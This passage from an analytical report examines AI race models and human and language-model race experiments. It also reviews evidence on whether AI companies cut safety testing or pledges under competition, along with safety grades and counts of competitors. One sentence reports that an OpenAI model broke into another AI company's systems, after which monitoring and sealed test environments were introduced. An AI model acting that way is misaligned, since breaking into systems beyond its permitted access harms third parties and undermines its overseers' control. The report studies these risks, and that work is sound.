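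In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a market worth 4 per round. The prize is therefore worth 100 per round to a careful winner, and 150 to one that cuts corners with *v* = 1.5 and so finishes in two-thirds of the time. With *p* at 0.5 and market income left out, a company earns the following per round.

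| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

A company earns more by being unsafe whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so unsafe play spreads. Yet two unsafe companies earn 37.5 each, while two safe ones would earn 50. The two-team example has the same dilemma, but here an unsafe company endangers only itself.

Other values of *p* change the picture. Two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones when

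*p* < 1 − 1/*v*,

and safe play takes over only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. If the chance of disaster is below 0.33, companies cut corners and are better off for it. If it is above 0.78, safe play spreads without regulation. Companies choose unsafe play that leaves them all worse off only when the chance is between the two limits, and Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe play in that range.

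In these formulas, the harmful range still runs from 0.01 to 0.67 when unsafe play is only 1% faster (*v* = 1.01), because a company with even the slightest lead wins the whole prize. Showing that precautions barely slow development therefore wouldn't remove the pressure to skip them in a close race of this kind. Large differences in ability would remove it, as they do in the 2013 model when *µ* is high, but the companies in Han and colleagues' race are equally able.

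Copying a rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't help in the short race, because a company that plays safe for one round against an unsafe rival falls behind and never catches up. Making the disaster shared, so that it also wipes out the careful company's earnings, doesn't change the limits either, because that company had already lost the prize. More competitors make things worse. With five, safe play takes over only above 0.94 instead of 0.78, since one unsafe company is enough to beat all the others.

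In a long race, income from each round matters more than the prize. Over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 comes to 0.01 per round, while the market is worth 4 per round. Being found out is therefore a serious threat, because an unsafe company risks its market share for a prize that adds little. Suppose the chance of being found out is 50% per round and *p* is 0.1. A safe company earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, whose customers it often wins. An unsafe company earns 1.08 against a safe rival and 1.35 against an unsafe one. Safe play earns more on average across the two kinds of rival and tends to spread, even though two unsafe companies would each earn more than two safe ones.

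Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This follows only because they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the competing companies. In the example, unsafe companies earn more because they save the cost of precautions, and no customer or bystander is hurt. Even in the version with a shared disaster, the damage is limited to the competitors. If failures harm the public, unsafe play is socially desirable in a narrower range of cases, in both the short race and the long one.

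The reversal also occurs at moderate risk with little monitoring, but in that case it depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff table. A company that copies an unsafe rival plays unsafe in almost every round, yet its payoff against that rival isn't reduced for its own risk of disaster. With *v* = 1.5 and no monitoring, copying companies outcompete unsafe ones once *p* exceeds 0.25, although two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones until *p* reaches 0.5. Applying the risk to the copying company raises the first threshold to 0.5, so the two thresholds coincide and the reversal disappears.

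Han and colleagues also leave out the possibility that carelessness might slow a company down. They note that the race could take longer if unsafe work is detected or the public loses trust in AI. A company that skips tests might then finish later than a careful one.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a version of this game for money. Each participant ran a company that raced against one other participant's. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move advanced it 1.5. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both moved safely and 2 each if both moved unsafely. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.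 Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Unsafe moves increased a player's risk of losing everything earned in the race, but the risk applied only to players who won or tied. A player who never played safe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always played unsafe would expect to earn 6.8 units each from a nine-round race, while two who always played safe would earn 59 each.

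Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypotheses that people would play safer under a 90% maximum than under 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played unsafe 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and their 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

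The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later, after seeing that many people opened with an unsafe move. This group played unsafe 64% of the time. A figure caption reverses the result, but the averages and test statistics both show that this group took more risk. The difference is weak evidence that the size of the risk matters, because this group played months later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex and nationality.

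The prize structure may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. That move carries a 10% risk of losing everything under the 90% maximum and a 7% risk under the 60% maximum, so the expected payoff is about 99 or 103 units, compared with 59 for a tie. But participants played unsafe far more than once, and a winner who did so 56% of the time under the 90% maximum had about an even chance of losing everything.

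Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. The clearest is that players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two bold players will make many unsafe moves even if neither responds to the other. A separate analysis that allowed each pair its own level of risk-taking gave a factor of only 1.3, which fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, where *p* is now the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance).

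The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risk when both had played safe in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's opening move (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those behind were estimated to take less risk. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position had the same effect after every kind of round, found slightly more unsafe play among those ahead. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

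The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and unsafe moves always gave a larger immediate payoff. Showing that would require a comparison group without rivals. The experiment also doesn't test whether precautions slow progress, because the rules ensured that they did. Finally, the risk fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment leaves out the harm to others that is central to the 2013 model.

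### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the two-player race with language models in place of human players. Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Humans averaged 56%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 22% and 33%.

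The next table shows how unsafe play changed with the maximum risk. The prediction in the first row comes from a simulation like the one used for the repeated race, with four strategies and a strong tendency for players to copy successful ones. The human figures exclude the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
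| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these players, human or artificial, showed the predicted collapse of unsafe play at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the simulation close to the human averages only by weakening the influence of higher payoffs and adding more random choice. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, playing unsafe on almost every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest.

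GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to the human one, but it responded little to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Even for people, that predictor was weak. A statistical model given both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number classified human choices with a balanced accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Pham and colleagues also sorted all the players by their sequences of moves and positions, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

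Instructions had a much larger effect on the language models than the stakes had on people. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a given appetite for risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Without such a description, GPT-5-nano took more risk in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%) in races with three to five companies. With the boldest descriptions, it took more risk in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%), perhaps because the models that took the most risk were the ones that got ahead.

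It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model outside this group, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may do better, but they were not given the same test, so a low rate of unsafe play could mean either caution or a failure to keep track of who was ahead.

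## Whether companies cut safety work to keep up

In race models, a company pressed by rivals takes fewer precautions than it would alone. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have done alone, so the evidence has to come from companies that did less than before, or less than they had promised, while a rival was close. The several such cases since 2022 differ in how much the missing precaution mattered and in how strong the evidence is that pressure from a rival was the reason.

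### Two chatbots in a hurry, 2022–2023

Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but kept it from general release, partly because a bot that invents facts could damage the reputation of its search engine. Three weeks after the launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the paper described an internal presentation with plans to speed up the reviews that check whether a product is fair and ethical, and to reconsider how much risk Google would accept in a release. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March.

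The date of the rival's launch is known, the presentation links the launch to the reviews, and the change was in the predicted direction. But Google was risking mainly its own reputation. A patent race with no risk of shared disaster would produce the same haste, so the case is only weak evidence for a model that includes that risk.

Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023 and openly presented it as a challenge to Google. In long conversations the bot insulted users and declared its love to a reporter, and after about ten days Microsoft capped the length of conversations. Microsoft had a small share of the search market, so it had little to lose from a bad answer and much to gain from attention. But it was ahead in AI, because it had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Its risk-taking fits the 2013 model if it is treated as a laggard in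 search, but not if it is treated as a leader in AI. Microsoft could also repair the failure within days, which is not true of the disaster in the race models.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2024–2025

OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. The date suggests that OpenAI was thinking about Google but doesn't prove it.

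Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), resigned the same month. He had disagreed with the leadership about safety and complained that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Leike was well placed to know, but his complaint was about products, not rivals, and a company with no competitor may also prefer profitable work to unprofitable research.

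In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests were also less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless" when the models required more caution. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) includes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that arms-race dynamics could lead to a dangerous dash for AI.

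This case is the closest to what the race models describe. It concerns tests for severe dangers, several insiders confirm it, and OpenAI's rivals had drawn much closer since GPT-4. Part of the reduction in testing time has an innocent explanation, because a small update needs less testing than a new model. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. Suppose a company used to make one big release a year after 26 weeks of tests, and now makes the same progress in 13 small releases with two weeks of tests each. The testing time per release has fallen by 92%, but the yearly total is still 26 weeks.

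Automation can't shorten every test, though. To find out whether a model helps a beginner make a dangerous virus, researchers may have to watch people work in a laboratory for months. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. A developer that gives its testers only days can't get this kind of evidence. The race may also be the reason releases have sped up, in which case the faster pace doesn't justify the shorter tests that result from it.

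When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework. A former employee told the newsletter that details about safety procedures were so closed off, even inside the company, that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Outsiders are even less likely to be able to measure a safety level.

In 2025, two companies also released models before publishing their safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A model card describes a model's tests and known risks. xAI released Grok 4 in July without one and published it in August. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it prevents outsiders from objecting before the release. Neither company gave competition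 as the reason, so both cases fit the prediction but don't confirm it.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, contains its rules for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. A group of safety managers judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

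In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI says it may lower these requirements if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stricter. Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because its safety managers also consider how much risk other companies' systems already pose.

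In the two-team example at the start, each team gained by being slightly less careful than the other, so both became less and less careful. OpenAI's clause forbids that step, because the company may lower its safety level towards a rival's but not below it. If all developers had such a clause and obeyed it, none could cut first. But one developer without a clause would be enough to start the others cutting, and that developer's safety level would then be the only fixed limit on how far they could go. The other limit, that overall risk must not rise much, depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

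The clause is a plan for a possible situation and does not itself cut safety work. Because it requires a public announcement, outsiders should be able to see when OpenAI uses it. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) made this the headline of their report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. It did not mention rivals.

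### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It gave up that commitment in February 2026. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the industry. The strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model's files against theft by the best-equipped states, are now only recommendations.

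Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. In its policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

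Anthropic itself named its rivals as a reason for promising less, which companies rarely do. That explanation should be treated with some caution, because blaming competitors is more respectable than admitting to wanting revenue. Anthropic also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for any company acting alone. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

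*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, finds that the update leaves existing protections in place and weakens only promises about stronger ones. Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version widened this to any case in which another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

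Anthropic's new policy has an appendix about competitors that covers "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's promises to delay work on these models depend on how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are.

| | All close rivals demonstrably careful | Some close rivals careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic clearly ahead** | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | The same |
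| **Rivals close behind or ahead** | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary | No promise to delay |

If a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

Both cells in the upper row follow the logic of the 2013 model under public information, where the leader can take care in proportion to its lead. The promise in the lower left cell resembles the strategy in repeated games of being careful as long as others are. The lower right cell is a close race against careless rivals, where the model predicts the most danger, and Anthropic makes no commitment there. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in such cases too, and described this as mostly a clarification. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic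 writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without its pledge to pause, although they doubted it would have kept that pledge. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a costly pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

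### Whether holding back alone would help

Anthropic's argument is partly game-theoretic, and that part can be tested with the 2013 model. In the earlier example with public information, the leader has a capability of 1.5, the second team has 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, so the risk of disaster is 40%.

If the leader has made a binding promise to take full care, its score falls to 0.5. The second team can then win with any safety level below 0.7, and it has no reason to go much lower, since it would share in any disaster. It therefore wins at just under 0.7, with a risk of about 30%. The promise makes the leader lose the race, but it also makes the world safer, because the second team no longer has to be so careless to win.

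Adding a third team reverses the result. Suppose the third team's capability is 1.1 and the leader has committed to full care. The second team leads the third by only 0.1, so to stay ahead it can keep a safety level of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Without that commitment, the leader would still have won at a safety level of 0.6, with a risk of 40%.

| | Leader free to cut | Leader bound to full care |
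|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 40% | 30% |
| **Three teams, two of them close together** | 40% | 80% |

In this calculation, Anthropic's claim that the least careful would set the pace holds when several rivals are close to one another, but not when there is only one. With one rival and an enmity of 0.5, a binding promise lowers the risk if the lead is under a third and raises it if the lead is between a third and a half. If the lead is larger, the leader takes full care with or without the promise.

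In 2026 Anthropic had several close rivals, which supports its argument. But the model assumes that a paused company has influence only through its place in the race. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have credibly signalled serious danger and could have moved others to act. If the pause had led to regulation, the second and third teams would no longer have been free to choose 0.2.

### More precautions against greater dangers

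Much of the evidence since 2022 suggests that companies have expanded their safety work. By Williams and Freund's count, the number of companies with a safety framework for frontier models rose from zero in 2022 to twelve by early 2026. Anthropic says its framework led it to build programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable, and some other companies have built similar programs.

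Outsiders now test some models before release, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of external testers. Companies have also held models back. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June it offered the public a successor with stronger safeguards.

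Some of the newer precautions require substantial computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after one of its models broke into another AI company's systems, and it also began to rewrite the framework that contains the clause on careless rivals. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage: sealed test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and measures against misuse after release.

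The number of rivals grew and the gaps between them narrowed during the same years, so this growth in precautions appears to count against the prediction. But other changes may have outweighed the effect of rivalry. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and the Future of Life Institute links new or fuller frameworks at five companies to approaching legal deadlines. Developers may also have come to fear a disaster more as their models improved. In the 2013 model, greater fear of disaster lowers enmity, which makes teams more careful.

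Counting precautions also leaves out how dangerous the AI is. In the 2013 model, the safety level depends on the AI's capabilities as well as its makers' precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's filters used to let through 10% of dangerous requests and now let through 1%, but the average harm from each request that gets through has grown a hundredfold. The expected harm is then ten times greater, so the company's safety level has fallen even though it never cut a precaution.

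A company without rivals could wait until its filters had caught up with its models. Competition may therefore push companies less to remove safeguards than to proceed before better ones are ready. This makes Anthropic's retreat more important than it would seem from its unchanged list of safeguards, because the company had promised to wait.

The race models cover only the level of safety when a team builds the decisive AI. A company could rush products whose faults it can repair and become careful when a mistake might be final, or it could be careful now, while it gives up little by doing so, and stop when it is close to building the decisive AI. A week of testing for a chatbot in 2024 is weak evidence of which will happen. The two clauses on rivals are better evidence because they apply to the most dangerous models, and each makes the developer's level of care depend on what its competitors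 do.

### Grades over time

The most systematic series of safety grades comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on the risks of advanced AI. Since 2024 it has asked independent experts to grade the leading developers. The 2024 grades below come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The summer 2026 scores use a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table omits the summer 2025 edition.

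| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
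| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

From 2024 to winter 2025 the grades mostly rose or held. Over the next six months four companies fell, one rose and three did not change. Small changes in the method could have produced some of this apparent decline. OpenAI fell to a C by a margin of 0.02 of a point, and the text of the 2026 edition still gives it a C+. That edition also added indicators for harmful incidents and military use, and one of the seven experts on its panel was new. Each expert decides how to weigh the indicators, and not every expert grades every area.

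The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases with conditions about competitors. This finding is the most directly relevant to the race models. Several companies moved in the same direction, as the race models predict. But this doesn't show that one company's retreat caused another's, since all four also faced the same politics and difficult technical requirements.

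Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. That may make the grades severe, but it doesn't explain why they would change between editions. A more basic limit is that the experts rely mostly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

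Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limit, because it measures only what developers disclose, including about data and labour. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Stanford had replaced many of the indicators by then, which partly explains the fall.

Testing periods and staff numbers would be closer measures of the safety level in the game-theoretic models. Public information on testing periods consists of little more than scattered reports, like the one in the Financial Times, that compare GPT-4 with unnamed later AI models. For staff, the public evidence is resignations such as Leike's, which show discontent but not how many people remain or how much computing power they have.

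### Leaders and laggards

The 2013 model predicts, more specifically, that weaker teams take more risk, whether they know only their own capability or everyone's. The grades provide a partial test of this prediction. In the online race game, however, falling behind had only a weak and unstable effect on how people played.

The grades broadly fit the predicted pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and have the three highest grades. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten developers on the capability leaderboard the institute used to select companies, and its grade fell from D to F.

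Disclosure accounts for much of this pattern. Each of the five companies that answered the institute's survey scored higher than any of the four that didn't, and the two groups averaged 1.83 and 0.58. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others. xAI's grade fell to an F in the first edition for which it didn't answer. Careful companies may also be more likely to answer, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in precautions, but part of it comes from the scoring method.

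The institute's separate grades for current harms depend more on how the models perform in safety tests and less on published plans, and the gap there is narrower. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each get a C−, just below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. Both Chinese companies get an F for risk assessment, which depends heavily on documents. Neither has published a safety framework, and the institute thinks their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own choices.

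Company culture looks more important than size in explaining the grades. A large company can more easily pay for testers and report writers, but Google is far larger than Anthropic and scores lower, and Meta and xAI have enormous resources and score much lower still. People who left OpenAI, some of them worried about its approach to safety, founded Anthropic, which already had the best grade in 2024. Its higher grade is therefore unlikely to be a response to its current position in the race.

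Mistral objects that the index penalises developers who publish their models' files, known as weights, for anyone to download and adapt. It told Axios that customers can build in the safety controls they need and that open models are a check on the power of a few companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish weights too. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Publishing weights can also help a company that is behind win users from the leaders. If that is why these companies do it, their low grades would partly reflect the effect that the 2013 model predicts, even if none of them decided to skimp on safety.

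Being careful might also help a company become more capable. If business customers prefer a trustworthy supplier, as Askell and colleagues suggested they might, careful companies earn more and can afford better models. That would reverse the causation in the 2013 model, in which having a lead lets a team be more careful.

A better test would follow individual companies as they move ahead or fall behind, since their culture and country change slowly. The index can't yet support such a test because it is less than two years old, companies' scores have moved by a grade or less, and its indicators have changed over the same period.

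In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety level affects the disaster risk, so even a clear gap between leaders and laggards would have a limited effect on it. A failing grade for Mistral or xAI matters in the model only if one of them wins or if its presence forces the leaders to cut safety work. Among the likelier winners, Anthropic and OpenAI get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's.

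## The number of competing teams

The 2013 model uses *n* for the number of teams but gives no rule for counting them. A weak company matters only if it might win or makes a stronger one less careful, so a team is best defined as an independent decision-maker that is close enough to win.

How close a team must be to overtake the leader depends on how much time precautions take. In the 2013 model, a reckless team can overtake a fully careful leader only if it is less than one unit of capability behind. Similarly, a company four months behind could win if the leader's precautions took six months, but not if they took two. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best downloadable models have also trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

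Different ways of counting give very different values of *n*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses three companies, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also discusses a White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed in September 2026, although one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers that summer. Counting countries gives two, or one if China's lag, which Epoch AI measured at seven months on average, is too long for it to count as a competitor. Counting model releases gives the largest number but overstates *n*, because a company that releases five models in a year still makes its decisions as one team.

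In the 2013 model, with no information, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams, 33% with three, 67% with six and 78% with nine. The model's risk estimate for the same industry can therefore be zero or very high, depending on who counts as a team.

### When extra teams make the race safer

Adding teams usually raises the risk in the 2013 model, but can lower it under private information when *µ* is high. For example, when enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

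With two teams, a team takes full care if its capability is at least 1.5. Both fall short with probability (1.5/5)², or 9%. In those cases the winner's safety level averages two-thirds, so the risk is a third of 9%, or 3.0%. With five teams, full care requires a capability of at least 3. All five fall short with probability (3/5)⁵, or 7.8%. In those cases the winner's safety level averages five-sixths, so the risk is a sixth of 7.8%, or 1.3%.

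The benefit disappears if the field keeps growing, and it never appears if the teams can see one another's capabilities.

| Teams | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 32% |
| 10 | 17% | 38% |

The exception for teams with private information is a poor argument for encouraging more teams, because it doesn't apply to companies that publish test scores for their models.

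### When any team's AI can cause the disaster

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, all the teams use their AIs at the same time, and each team chooses how powerful to let its own become. An AI causes a catastrophe if its power exceeds a threshold, which is unknown and the same for every team. If there is no catastrophe, the teams compete for a prize, and more powerful AIs have a better chance of winning it. A team's payoff is *π* if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

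A team that is more restrained than its most reckless rival gives up part of its chance at the prize without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions until all the teams are equally restrained. How far they loosen them depends on the team that values the prize most. Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two teams and that adding more teams reduces recklessness.

The difference comes from when cutting corners harms a team. In the 2013 model, a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, which seldom happens in a large field. In Polborn's model, the most powerful AI endangers its owner whoever wins the prize, so the danger remains a strong deterrent however many rivals a team has. More rivals also reduce the gain from a little more power, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest.

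Polborn notes that the result requires a fairly small *π*. The exact limit follows from his equilibrium condition. The teams can stop only at a level of power where a further 1% increase would lower the chance of survival by at least

*α*(*n* − 1)*π* / [*n*(*n* + *π*)] per cent,

where *α* measures how much power matters in deciding who wins. If danger grows faster at higher levels of power, a higher figure means that the teams go further before they stop. In the terms of the 2013 model, *π* equals *e*/(1 − *e*), and the figure is highest when *n* is near

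1 + 1/√(1 − *e*).

The worst number of teams is two when enmity is 0.2 and four when it is 0.9. At 0.5, two and three are equally bad. When enmity is 1, every extra team makes the outcome worse, as it usually does in the 2013 model. The two models therefore differ mainly when enmity is low.

An extra team can also raise the risk by being more reckless than the others, so the risk depends on more than the number of teams. If two teams each value the prize at 0.5 and *α* is 1, the risk is 0.100. Adding a third team with the same valuation lowers it to 0.095, but adding one that values the prize at 1 raises it to 0.167.

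Polborn's comparison also assumes that the teams reach the safest equilibrium. An equilibrium in which every team is maximally reckless always exists too, because no team can lower the risk by itself.

### Why the field might stay small

These models take the number of teams as given, but companies choose whether to enter. Economists describe such a race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. If entry is expensive, few teams will enter.

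Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion, entry costs $40 billion, and each team's chance of winning is its share of all further research spending. If *n* equal teams enter, their research spending uses up most of the prize, and each expects to keep $1,000/*n*² billion before the entry cost. With five teams, each expects $40 billion, which just covers the entry cost. If a sixth entered, each would expect a loss. Supporting twice as many teams at the same entry cost would require a prize four times as large.

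Weaker teams drop out even without an entry cost. If four equally strong teams lead the race, a fifth does best to spend nothing when its research costs over a third more than theirs.

Income from lesser products makes room for more teams. If each team could earn back $30 billion of its entry cost by selling chatbots, there would be room for ten. A tax on the prize reduces the number. Without the chatbot income, a 64% tax would leave room for only three teams. But a tax works only if a government could still collect it from the winner of such a race.

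### Racing for something not worth having

As described earlier, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* divide their resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources, such as money and computers, among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

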